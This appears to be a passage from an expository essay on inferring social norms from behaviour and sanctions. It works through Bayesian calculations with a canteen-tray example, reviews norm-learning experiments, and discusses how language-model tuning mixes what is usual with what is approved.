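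Adults may also infer that a behaviour is required when they see others conform to it closely. *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* (2021) concluded that most participants shifted their social behaviour mainly because of normative expectations. They either presumed that an authority wanted them to, or learned that the people they observed followed the norm very closely. Close conformity is weak evidence of a requirement, though, when few people would be tempted to act otherwise.

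People can also be wrong about what is common. Cecconi and colleagues cite a six-year study at the University of Virginia in which researchers corrected students' mistaken beliefs about how much others on campus drank. Alcohol-related harm among students fell dramatically. An observer who notices noisy drinkers more than quiet abstainers would misjudge first what students usually do and then what they expect of each other.

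### Why the inference is often reasonable

Treating common behaviour as required is partly justified, because people tend to do what they approve of. Suppose a newcomer could list 100 things people might do in the canteen, of which 30 are required and 70 are optional. If nearly everyone does 27 of the required things and 14 of the optional ones, then 27 of the 41 common behaviours are required. Learning that a behaviour is common therefore raises the probability that it is required from 30% to 66%.

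On the same figures, the newcomer would be wrong about one usual behaviour in three. Whether that is acceptable depends on how it uses the conclusion. Copying all 41 behaviours would waste some effort on the 14 optional ones but avoid nearly all the sanctions. Demanding all 41 from everybody else would make the newcomer a nuisance. Three-year-olds who protest at a new way of handling an object are using weak evidence to make demands of others, which is riskier than using it to guide their own behaviour.

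Quick inference is also useful to someone who moves between groups. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) found that children adapted how they treated others after only brief exposure to a new social environment. A child who waited for proof of each norm would remain an outsider for much longer. Guessing too many rules may do children little lasting harm, because they can drop a mistaken rule later if someone explains the mistake. A program that can't be corrected this way has more reason to be careful about inferring rules.

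### Telling a norm from a habit

An observer can tell the explanations apart by looking for situations where they predict different things. For the canteen trays, the predictions would be roughly as follows.

| Explanation | The rack moves upstairs | A diner leaves a tray | A bystander notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Many still return trays | May hide it or apologise | May object |
| Shared taste | Tidy people still return trays | Dislikes the mess | May dislike the mess too |
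| Convenience | Few return trays | Shows no concern | Pays no attention |
| Physical limit | Few return trays if no gate makes them | Had to get round the gate | Wonders how |
| Imitation | Depends on the first few diners | May feel conspicuous | May look surprised |
| Unenforced convention | A new habit may form | Puts up with any inconvenience | May look puzzled |

Moving the rack shows whether people comply when it is inconvenient. If diners climb a flight of stairs with their trays, convenience can't be the reason. They might still do it because they like a clean room, or because they are afraid of being told off. *The emergence of human prosociality* makes a related point that someone who follows a norm may be committed to it or may only want to avoid sanctions. This distinction matters less to a newcomer who only wants to know whether the norm exists, since commitment and fear of sanctions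 both imply that it does.

Observing the same person when their goals change helps to rule out taste as the explanation. Someone who returns a tray on a quiet day may just like tidiness. If they also return it when rushing to catch a train, their reason must be stronger than their other wishes that day. The observer could also follow diners to a second canteen. Those who like tidy tables should return their trays there too, so if they don't, taste is a poor explanation for what they did in the first canteen, and they may have been following a local norm.

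The behaviour of people who don't comply is especially useful for detecting a norm that most people break. If seven diners in ten leave their trays but look round first, or mutter that they are in a hurry, they probably expect disapproval. Drivers who brake when they see a police car show that they know the limit and fear a fine, but they might not care what other drivers think. An apology can also mislead, since a diner who drops a tray may be apologising for the noise. And somebody who leaves a tray openly may be defying a norm that everyone else accepts.

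A bystander's objection, like any other sanction, is stronger evidence of a rule if the person objecting has nothing to gain. *The emergence of human prosociality* argues that people who enforce an arbitrary convention when they aren't affected show that they care about how their group does things. In the canteen, the observer should therefore give more weight to an objection from a diner at a distant table than to one from the cleaner.

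The observer also has to tell disapproval from surprise, since a stare might come from either. If a diner balances a tray on their head, bystanders will look up even if none of them minds. The observer can learn more from what the bystanders do next, such as whether they try to stop the diner or complain to a friend about the diner's behavior.

Mild reactions are easy to miss. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) describes a simulated community in which agents form norms by talking to one another and observing conflicts. Descriptive norms took longer to emerge than others. The researchers hypothesize that breaking a descriptive norm generally causes a less serious conflict, which gave the agents less to notice. This difference in severity could help an observer tell descriptive norms from the others, if it notices the milder reactions.

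Comparing groups can provide evidence that no single group can. *Normative Feeling* (2024) proposes that a normative process should be able to produce different stable outcomes under the same conditions, because what a norm requires is partly arbitrary. The researchers repeatedly ran two simulations, one in which agents punished each other and one in which they only competed for a shared resource. Only punishment produced behaviour that was uniform within each run but differed on average between runs.

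An observer could apply this test to ten canteens with the same layout. If nearly everyone returns trays in five of them and almost nobody does in the other five, the layout can't be the reason. But imitation or an unenforced convention could also produce this pattern. The simulation compared punishment only with competition, so it doesn't show that the test would rule out either explanation. The observer would still need to see how people react to someone who does things differently.

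Invented figures show how two well-chosen observations can make a norm very likely, even when a thousand trays returned to a rack beside the exit could not. Suppose the observer gives a norm a 20% probability, shared taste 20%, convenience 40% and imitation 20%. The rack moves upstairs, and the next diner carries a tray up to it. If the chance of this is 70% under a norm, 40% under shared taste, 5% under convenience and 30% under imitation, the probability of the norm rises to 47% and that of convenience falls to 7%. Then somebody leaves a tray behind, and a diner across the room objects. If the chance of an objection is 20% under a norm and 1% otherwise, the probability of the norm rises to 95%.

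Even a clear objection doesn't prove that the norm already existed. If people judge behaviour more harshly because it is rare, as Lindström and colleagues found, a bystander may object to an abandoned tray only because everyone else returns theirs. Once enough people react like this, the habit has become a norm. The observer would then be right to infer one, even though people started returning trays because the rack was conveniently placed.

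### Rolling through stop signs

The gap between usual and required behaviour also matters for self-driving cars. In the United States, the law requires drivers to stop completely at a stop sign, but many roll through slowly if the junction is clear. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" software could make them do the same.

Tesla's designers deliberately programmed its cars to make rolling stops; the cars did not learn the habit by watching other drivers. According to Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, the function worked only if the owner had switched it on, the car was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour, and every road leading into the junction had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Visibility also had to be good enough, with no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or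 cyclists detected near the junction. The designers had copied a common practice, along with the precautions that a careful driver might take, but the regulator held them to the written rule, and Tesla disabled the function with a software update.

A car that learns from recordings of human drivers could also learn to roll through stop signs without anyone deciding that it should. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes how Tesla began training a newer system on video clips that staff had selected as examples of good human driving. The clips therefore reflect the staff's judgement about how people should drive, as well as how people do drive. But staff who roll through stop signs themselves may not think of it as a fault, and would then pass the habit on to the car.

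Reuters reported in October 2025 that the regulator was seeking information from Tesla about a driving mode called "Mad Max", after some drivers said that it exceeded speed limits. It can be hard to tell from outside whether such speeding comes from a setting that the company chose or from the human driving in the training data. A newcomer that learned the rules of the road by watching traffic would count the car as another driver who ignores the limit.

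## Combining punishments and behaviour

A newcomer who learned the rules of the road only from how fast people drive would pick up their bad habits along with their norms. Also noticing which drivers other people honk at would help, but on most journeys nobody honks, and how people drive is the only evidence. To use both signals, the newcomer needs a way to combine them without counting the same evidence twice.

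### Multiplying the two ratios

After each journey, the observer designed by Cranefield and colleagues multiplies the odds of each candidate norm by two likelihood ratios, one for the route and one for any sanctions along the way.

Two likelihood ratios multiply if the signals are independent given the norm. This means that neither signal would help someone who already knew whether the norm existed to predict the other. Acts and sanctions fail this test as they stand, because people punish violations more often than other acts. Cranefield and colleagues deal with this by calculating the chance of a sanction for the particular act that came before it:

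P(act and sanction | norm) = P(act | norm) × P(sanction | act, norm)

This equation always holds, so the observer can multiply the two ratios if it has the right probabilities for each part.

Suppose that 30% of diners in the canteen would leave their trays if there were no norm, people punish 20% of violations, and the background punishment rate is 1%. Diners who respect the norm always return their trays, and those who ignore it leave them 30% of the time. The table gives the product of the two ratios in a canteen where nearly everyone respects the norm and in one where most people ignore it.

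| What the observer sees | 99% respect the norm | 30% respect the norm |
|---|---|---|
| A diner returns a tray | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| A diner leaves a tray and nobody objects | 0.008 | 0.56 |
| A diner leaves a tray and somebody objects | 0.21 | 14.6 |

In the first canteen, the observer expected almost nobody to abandon a tray if there were a norm against it, so seeing a diner do so divides the odds of a norm by 100. The telling-off then multiplies the odds by about 21, which still leaves them lower than before the diner left the tray. In the second canteen, the observer half expected the violation, so it cancels little of the telling-off's effect.

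### When the signals share a cause

The product is too large if something other than the norm causes both signals. Oldenburg and Tan point out that sanctions are evidence of a norm and also a motive to comply with it. Suppose one bad-tempered diner scolds everybody who leaves a tray, and the regulars start returning their trays to avoid a scene. An observer who sees the scoldings and the high compliance counts them as two reasons to believe in a norm, although both come from one person's temper.

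Several sanctions from the same person overlap in a similar way. Radkani and colleagues found that people who see a punishment may doubt the punisher instead of condemning the act. This doubt applies to everything the punisher does. If there is a 5% chance that this diner would scold people over trays whether or not a norm existed, the diner's scoldings together can multiply the odds that a norm exists by at most 20. An observer that treated three scoldings as independent, each multiplying the odds by 20.8, would multiply them by 9,000 in total.

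Punishers may also influence one another. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports an experiment in which 314 participants chose how to respond to norm violations, with options including gossip, exclusion and confrontation, before and after seeing other people's choices. Participants who had seen others gossip became more likely to gossip, and this likelihood rose less among those who had seen others exclude or confront the violator. If the second and third people to frown at a diner are following the first, the observer has less evidence than three independent frowns would provide.

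Violators may also time their violations to avoid punishment. In the simulation of silly rules by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, outsiders broke a rule only when the bystander wasn't going to punish them. An observer in such a group would see only unpunished violations and take each as evidence against the norm, even though most members might be willing to enforce it.

A cautious observer could count a series of related events as one event. It could also treat the suspected cause as a rival explanation, as Radkani's participants seem to do with a punisher's motives, but it would then have to estimate more unknowns from the same few events.

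### How much the observer learns from each act

An observer with limited attention may want to know which signal to watch more closely. One way to compare them is to average the natural logarithm of each signal's likelihood ratio, measured in nats, over the acts people would perform if the norm existed. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the nats from the two signals add up. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes 4.6 nats.

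Let t be the temptation rate and x the share of acts that break the norm when it exists. Let b be the background punishment rate and c the chance that a violation draws a punishment of either kind. The averages are:

- behaviour: (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − t)] + x ln(x/t)
- sanctions: x × [c ln(c/b) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − b))]

The next table illustrates these formulas with the invented canteen, where t is 0.3, b is 0.01 and c is 0.208. The last two columns give the average number of acts an observer using only one signal would need to see to move from even odds to 100 to 1.

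| Diners who respect the norm | Violations per 1,000 acts | Nats per act from behaviour | Nats per act from sanctions | Acts needed, behaviour only | Acts needed, sanctions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 0.34 | 0.0014 | 14 | 3,400 |
| 90% | 30 | 0.25 | 0.014 | 19 | 340 |
| 52% | 144 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 69 | 70 |
| 30% | 210 | 0.02 | 0.095 | 220 | 48 |

The observer learns about 250 times as much from behaviour as from sanctions when compliance is 99%, but more than four times as much from sanctions as from behaviour when it is 30%. The reaction to each violation provides an average of 0.45 nats, so the information from sanctions grows in proportion to the number of violations. The information from behaviour shrinks as compliance falls because people who ignore the norm behave as everyone would without it.

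The two signals are about equally informative when 52% of diners respect the norm. Combining them also helps most at roughly this rate, where the observer would need 35 acts with both signals, half as many as with either alone. At 99% compliance it would need 14 acts with or without the sanctions.

The compliance rate below which sanctions become a better signal than behaviour depends on how strictly people enforce the norm. If they punished 98% of violations, as in the experiments by Cranefield and colleagues, that rate would be about 85%.

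The advantage of behaviour in the first row also depends on the temptation rate being right. If only 1% of diners would leave their trays if there were no norm, an observer that knew this would learn about 0.01 nats from each act and would need nearly 500 acts instead of 14.

An observer that didn't know the true temptation rate could be badly misled. Suppose there is no norm and only 5% of diners leave their trays, because the rack is on the way out, but the observer still assumes a temptation rate of 30% and 99% compliance with any norm. On average, each act adds 0.11 nats of evidence for a norm that doesn't exist. The lack of objections to the abandoned trays counts against the norm, but by only 0.01 nats per act. After about 48 acts, the observer would put the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of a norm.

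Using both signals doesn't protect the observer here, because the error in the stronger signal outweighs the correct evidence from the weaker one. The observer could protect itself by noticing that the signals conflict. If 20 diners have left their trays and nobody has objected, the observer should question its estimate of temptation before accepting the norm.

### A test of the combined method

Cranefield and colleagues tested the combined method in 2016 on the same network of 35 places and seven norms where plan recognition had done badly. A norm might ban one place or require agents to go to a particular place straight after another. The observer had 1,932 candidate norms. After each journey it ranked them by their odds, then treated the top 18 as real, even those it rated less likely than no norm at all.

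The researchers varied how often agents ignored the norms, from 1% of journeys to 100%, and report 50 repetitions of each experiment. They call this figure the probability of violation, although an agent that ignores the norms may still comply by accident. They compared the combined observer with two methods that each use mainly one signal, the event-mining algorithms of Savarimuthu and colleagues and the plan-recognition observer of Oren and Meneguzzi. As before, precision and recall describe journeys and not the norms themselves. After 20 observed journeys, the averages in per cent were:

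| Journeys on which agents ignored the norms | Combined: precision / recall | Event mining: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The combined observer did much better at every rate. In the last row, agents ignored the norms when choosing routes, so the observer could learn about them only from sanctions. It still allowed about three-quarters of the compliant journeys.

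Event mining depends on sanctions, but it got worse when violations were common because it inferred too many norms. It accepted about eight norms on average in the first row and 17 in the last, and together these ruled out every compliant journey. In the first row, violations were rare. There was only an 18% chance that any of 20 journeys ignored the norms, so most of the punishments in its data were probably background ones.

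The most important comparison for combining signals is between the Bayesian observer with and without sanctions. When agents ignored the norms on 1% of journeys, sanctions made little difference, with precision starting at about 60% with them and 55% without. At 30%, sanctions made a larger difference, raising precision but lowering recall. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that background punishments may have led the observer to avoid some permitted routes.

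This pattern agrees with the calculation for the canteen. With the researchers' settings, the sanction in a punished violation has a ratio of about 98. If agents ignore the norm 1% of the time, the violation itself has a ratio of 0.01, so the two ratios nearly cancel, with a product of about 1. If agents ignore the norm 30% of the time, the product is about 29.

However, the paper's conclusion says that sanctions substantially improve recall, which seems to conflict with its own results at the 30% rate. Cranefield and colleagues also reported a substantial improvement in recall in a two-page summary of earlier experiments from 2015, so the sentence may have been carried over from that summary. The description of the 2016 results is more specific and suggests that the benefit was in precision.

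Other features of the test make the results look better than they might be elsewhere:

- Enforcement was almost perfect, with about 98% of violations punished. Nobody has shown how the observer would do in a group that punishes one violation in five.
- The hidden norms were in the combined observer's own notation. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put the other methods at a disadvantage but consider the comparison fair, because they scored behaviour and not the wording of norms.
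- Some of the averages can't come from 50 runs. The average number of inferred norms is 17.95 in places, which is impossible for 50 whole numbers but fits 20. The averages in the table may therefore be less certain than the stated number of repetitions implies.

None of these points would account for a gap as large as 96% against 5%, but they mean the experiment is stronger evidence against the two older methods than for the value of adding sanctions to behaviour.

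### Searching for norms that work together

The 2016 observer scores each norm as if it were the only one, which fails when one norm modifies another. In the robot task described earlier, after a red block goes in zone 1, the next block must go in zone 2, but a square block may also go in zone 3. An observer that considered only the obligation would see a violation whenever the robot put a square block in zone 3 right after a red block in zone 1. It would need to consider the obligation and the exception together to see that the robot was complying.

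Comparing every combination is impossible when the notation allows conditions of any length. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* searches the combinations at random instead. Each candidate is an expression containing an obligation or a prohibition, with or without a permission that makes an exception to it. The observer works as follows:

1. Generate a random expression from a grammar, in which "no norm" has a prior probability of one half and shorter conditions are more likely than longer ones.
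2. Pick a random part of the expression and replace it with a new random part.
3. Calculate r, which is the prior probability of the new expression times the likelihood of the observations under it, divided by the same product for the old one. Adjust r if the change is easier to make in one direction than in the other.
4. Accept the new expression if r is at least 1. Otherwise accept it with probability r.
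5. Repeat thousands of times, and keep a record of the expressions visited.

This is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, one of the Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods. Occasionally accepting a worse expression lets the search escape from one that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. If the search runs for long enough, it visits each expression in proportion to its posterior probability. The observer can also include sanctions by multiplying their likelihood into step 3.

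Cranefield and Dhiman first reran the 2016 test, which included sanctions. When agents ignored the norms 1% of the time, the new method had 68% precision and 90% recall, compared with 65% and 96% for the older observer. When agents ignored them 30% of the time, the new method was about seven points worse on precision and five on recall. Its advantage is therefore that it can handle richer norms, though it is slightly less accurate where a full list of candidates is available.

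The robot task used behaviour alone. Even when the robot ignored the norm so often that the search sometimes missed it, an agent that followed the expression the search visited most often still behaved well. When the robot ignored the norm in 55% of runs, the agent's precision was 82% and its recall 94%. But the norm applies only to the block after a red one in zone 1, so an agent that knew nothing about it would also comply in many runs.

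The search also hadn't converged. Cranefield and Dhiman ran ten searches from different starting points and measured how much they disagreed with a statistic that should fall towards 1, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. They conclude that the method works for finding the best-scoring expression, but that longer runs may be needed before anyone relies on the probabilities. An agent would need those probabilities to decide whether to take a risk.

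### How people combine a violation and a rebuke

In Tan and Ong's study of trays and litter, the 200 participants also had to combine the two signals. In one story, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, unaware that Casey is watching. Casey can ask Bailey to return it or can stay silent. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

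In both stories, participants thought a norm was less likely after the violation, then more likely again if the bystander objected. The canteen calculation has the same two steps. People evidently assume that Bailey and Casey share a norm, so what Casey does can change how they interpret what Bailey did.

Tan and Ong compared three accounts of how people think norms and desires affect behaviour:

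- Fully connected: a norm changes what people want, and also affects what they do directly.
- Joint effect: norms and desires both affect what people do, but a norm doesn't change what anyone wants.
- Desire mediation: a norm affects what people do only by changing what they want.

Tan and Ong based each model's predictions on some participants' estimates and compared them with the judgements of about 50 others per story. The correlations were:

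| Model | Tray | Litter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.931 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 | 0.905 |

Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model, but the averages are close and the models rank in the opposite order on the tray story. The estimates themselves are better evidence for the fully connected model. Participants expected people to want different things where a norm existed, which contradicts the joint effect model. They also expected a norm to change what people did even when their desires stayed the same, which contradicts desire mediation.

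An observer who attributes a violation entirely to desire lowers the probability of a norm too little. This happened in the litter story, where the desire mediation model attributed the dropped paper to Avery's wish to drop it. An observer on a real street could make the same mistake by attributing every violation to selfishness.

Before anyone in the stories acted, many participants were already sure that both norms existed, so a fall in belief was easy to detect and a rise was hard to detect. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment with an unfamiliar society.

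Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, came closer to this with animated cartoon characters that might have norms about how to move and never punished each other. Before watching, participants gave each possible norm about an even chance. Afterwards, they thought the norm less likely than not if 25% of the characters they saw conformed, were undecided at 50%, and thought it more likely than not at 75% and 100%.

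These participants seem to have learned a lot from behaviour alone, although they had little other information. Duan and colleagues also conclude that people can infer norms without first inferring desires, whereas in Tan and Ong's preferred model the two are linked. The stories may explain this difference. People have obvious reasons to avoid carrying a tray across a room, but it is hard to guess why a cartoon character would want to move in a straight line.

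No experiment described here varied compliance and enforcement together while people learned an unfamiliar norm. It is therefore unclear whether people shift their attention from behaviour to sanctions as violations become more common, as the calculation suggests they should.

### Which signal to rely on

Which signal is best depends on conditions the observer can partly check, such as how often people break the supposed norm and who objects when they do. In the invented canteen, for example, if compliance is 30% and people punish only 2% of violations, sanctions provide 0.003 nats per act and behaviour provides 0.02. Behaviour is then the better evidence, though still weak.

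| Conditions | Signal to rely on | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Few violations, and people would clearly gain by breaking the norm | Behaviour | Overestimating the temptation |
| Few violations, and temptation is low or unknown | Neither yet: ask, or wait until complying becomes costly | Mistaking a habit for a norm |
| Frequent violations, and prompt sanctions from many people | Sanctions | Attributing a sanction to the wrong act |
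| Frequent violations, and hardly any sanctions | Behaviour, with low confidence | Concluding too soon that there is no norm |
| Sanctions from one person, or from people who gain by them | Behaviour, and sanctions from anyone with nothing to gain | Learning the punisher's wishes |
| Compliance only when a known punisher is present | Sanctions from other people | Counting fear of one person as a shared norm |

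## Language models: telling what is usual from what is required

A language model gets both signals, usually at different stages of its training. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues a passage in whatever way its training text makes likely. Developers then train the base model on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers. The result is a tuned model, which is what most people use.

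The text and the example answers are mostly evidence of what people say and do. Ratings and penalties are more like sanctions, because they express approval and disapproval.

### Combining text with ratings

In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict a score, r, that is higher for the answers people prefer. They then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from the base model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the formula for the ideal result:

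tuned probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(r/β)

A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the base model. Tuning multiplies the base model's odds between any two answers by a factor that depends on the difference in their scores, much as an observer multiplies its prior odds by a likelihood ratio.

Suppose a base model continues a story about a canteen, and the diner returns the tray in 20% of its versions because that is how often diners do so in its training text. Raters prefer stories about tidy diners, by a margin of 3β. Training on their preferences raises the odds of a returned tray from 1/4 to about 5, a probability of 83%. Another model might reach the same 83% because most diners in its training text were tidy and its raters didn't care. Someone who read only the finished stories couldn't tell whether the raters' preferences had raised the rate.

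Tuning doesn't have to blur description and approval, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. For example, raters could prefer stories with tidy diners and still prefer accurate answers about how many people return their trays. Finding out whether tuned models actually keep the two apart requires experiments.

### Where the comparison with sanctions fails

A base model learns from stated norms and reported sanctions as well as from descriptions of behaviour. Etiquette guides, notices and complaints state rules outright, and many stories describe one person telling off another. A newcomer silently watching a canteen, by contrast, has to infer every rule. Text is also an uneven record of behaviour, since few people bother to write that somebody returned a tray.

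Ratings differ from sanctions because they compare answers instead of marking violations. Raters pick the better of two answers even when both are rude or both are polite. In the usual method, only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and no particular score separates allowed answers from forbidden ones.

A harmless answer loses about half of its comparisons with other harmless answers, so the background punishment rate is in effect about 50%. Suppose an answer that breaks a norm loses to a harmless one 95% of the time. One loss then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, compared with 98 for a punished violation in a strictly policed group. Seven losses would still raise even odds to about 90 to 1, so developers can make up for weak evidence by collecting a lot of it.

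The raters may not belong to the group that the model later deals with. Their ratings show what they like in an answer about canteens, and this may have little to do with whether anyone in a particular canteen minds what others do with their trays.

Raters may also prefer an answer because it is usual. Zhang, Yu and colleagues blame this for tuned models repeating the same joke or story opening. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*, the researchers studied 6,874 pairs of answers and found that raters consistently preferred the familiar, typical ones. If so, the two signals overlap, and tuning counts what is usual twice. An answer that the base model favours by 4 to 1 could end up favoured by 16 to 1, even if no rater thought the alternative was wrong.

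### Samples that lean towards the ideal

People's idea of a normal amount tends to fall between the average and the ideal, and language models show something similar when they pick an example. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, asked models three separate questions about each of 500 quantities. For television, the questions were how many hours a person watches in a day on average, how many would be ideal, and simply how many hours a person watches. They treated the last answer as a sample and measured its drift from the average:

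α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

A is the average the model reports, I is its ideal and S is its sample. The sign term is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample lies on the ideal's side of the average. If a model gave an average of four hours, an ideal of two and a sample of three, α would be 1. Dividing α by the distance between the average and the ideal gives 0.5, so the sample is halfway from the average to the ideal.

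For 444 of the quantities, GPT-4 gave usable answers in which the average and the ideal differed. Its sample was on the same side of the average as the ideal for 304 of these (68%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

These averages come from the model itself, so the test doesn't show whether the samples are further from the truth than the averages. To control the facts, Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 a list of the hours 100 people spent on it, apparently weekly totals, with a mean of about 45. Each total had a grade from A+ to D−, so the list in effect paired what people did with how much somebody approved of it. They then asked GPT-4 for a sample number of hours.

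| Hours with the best grades | Average the model reported | Mean of its samples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Close to the mean | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 could report the average correctly whatever the grades were, but the grades still shifted its samples. The shift was nearly five times as large when low numbers earned the best grades. It also appeared with wordings other than "pick a sample number", which could sound like a request for a good number after a list of grades. Explicitly telling GPT-4 to avoid bias didn't remove the shift.

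Ratings can't be the whole explanation, because base models also lean toward the ideal. The table covers models from Meta's Llama family and gives the share of quantities for which each model's sample fell on the ideal's side.

| Model (parameters) | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 61% | 72% |
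| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 73% | 78% |

The base models averaged 12 points above chance and the tuned models 19, so about two-thirds of the lean was there before tuning. The lean was statistically significant in every model except the smallest base model. Sivaprasad and colleagues leave open where the ideals come from. The obvious explanation is that people write about how things should be as well as how they are.

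This lean toward the ideal could do harm where a user expects a realistic figure. The researchers told GPT-4 to act as a doctor and estimate recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, its estimate differed from its own average in the direction of its ideal, which was usually shorter than the average. A hospital that used such estimates to plan its beds would tend to expect patients to leave sooner than they actually do.

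The models' ideals may also differ from people's. Across the quantities that the researchers compared with human studies, the size of the models' drift was almost uncorrelated with the size of people's (−0.02). A newcomer that mixed what is usual with what ought to be, as people do, could therefore still be wrong about what ought to be.

A user who wants to know what is usual should ask for the average or the whole distribution rather than an example. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a related gap, between describing a distribution and sampling from it, and traces it to post-training. So asking a tuned model once what share of a canteen's diners return their trays may give a more accurate answer than asking it to play a thousand diners, one at a time.

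### Predicting what people will do

If tuning teaches a model what people approve of, it might make the model worse at predicting what they do. Shapira and colleagues tested this on 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a tuned version from the same developer. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, for example, two players took turns proposing how to split some money, which lost value with each round of delay.

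The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of a game up to a decision, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject". They judged the better model in each pair by whose probabilities correlated more closely with people's choices. They excluded a pair if either model put too little probability on the permitted words, or if neither model predicted well, which removed about half of the possible comparisons.

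They also ran the test on games that people played only once and on choices between two lotteries.

| Task | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-choice games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the games with several rounds. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, their median lead in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the repeated two-choice games.

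Base models still won about five times as often when both models received identical prompts, so the format of the prompt doesn't explain the result. Asking the descriptive question directly didn't close the gap either. When the prompt for bargaining and negotiation told the models to predict what a human would do, base models won 105 comparisons to 3.

Tuned models did better in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, but worse from the second round on. In bargaining they won the first round by 61 to 32 and lost the later ones by 82 to 4. So tuning made the models worse at predicting how people react to the way somebody has treated them, for example by retaliating, but it didn't make them worse at every kind of prediction.

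Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuned models predict what people endorse. Their evidence from the one-shot games is that tuned models' predictions correlated more strongly with a Nash equilibrium (0.41) than base models' predictions did (0.28). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's own choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62.

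But equilibrium play can be the opposite of the behaviour raters approve of. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by betraying the other, while raters would presumably prefer cooperation. Tuned models were better at predicting people in that type of game too, by 57 pairs to 14. "Normative" here covers both equilibrium play and behaviour raters approve of, and neither is quite the same as what a group requires of its members. The experiment provides strong evidence that tuning makes models worse at predicting people with a shared history, but weaker evidence about why this happens.

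All 120 pairs were open-weight models, whose developers publish them for anyone to run, because companies with closed models don't release the base versions.

### Who is likely to be chosen, and who should be

A tuned model could still keep the two questions apart if the user specifies which one they are asking. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, tested six models on 697 scenarios from areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. Each scenario describes two people with identical qualifications or circumstances who differ in race and often also in gender, class or age. One belongs to a historically privileged group and the other to a marginalised one. The researchers asked each model who was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should get it.

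Another language model then judged whether each answer treated the two people equally or favoured one of them. It agreed with a human judge on 98.8% of a sample of 720 answers. The main measure is:

separation = share of equal answers to "should" − share of equal answers to "likely"

A model scores +1 if it always treats the pair equally when deciding and never does when predicting. It scores zero if it treats the pair equally at the same rate in both tasks.

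Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 on average across the six areas. It gave equal answers to 79% of the "should" questions, which implies that it did so for about 24% of the "likely" ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52, too close to Sonnet's score to rank the two. Mistral Large 3 scored +0.42, Qwen3-32B +0.06 and GPT-5.5 −0.14.

An instruction in some of the prompts lowered GPT-5.5's score, so the score doesn't mean that the model confused predictions with decisions. GPT-5.5 gave an equal answer to almost every "likely" question, including 98% of those where the two people differed in race. In 255 scenarios, including all those about hiring and housing, only the "should" prompt ended with an instruction to select one candidate. GPT-5.5 sometimes obeyed, which lowered its share of equal answers to the "should" questions. When Bhargava and colleagues removed the instruction, its score rose to +0.02.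 It then treated people equally whichever question it was asked, much like somebody who says that diners return their trays because they ought to.

Such answers might also reflect reasonable caution about predicting discrimination in a single case. They count against the model either way, and the measure doesn't test whether any prediction is accurate.

Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment is a contested target. Some people think a decision-maker should favour the marginalised candidate of two equally qualified candidates. The researchers argue that the separation score is meaningful on either view because it ignores which candidate a model favours. That claim seems too strong. In the paper's opening example, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that an employer would interview the privileged candidate, then chose the other candidate when asked who should get the interview. The model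 clearly distinguished the two questions, but the pair adds nothing to its score because neither answer treated the candidates equally.

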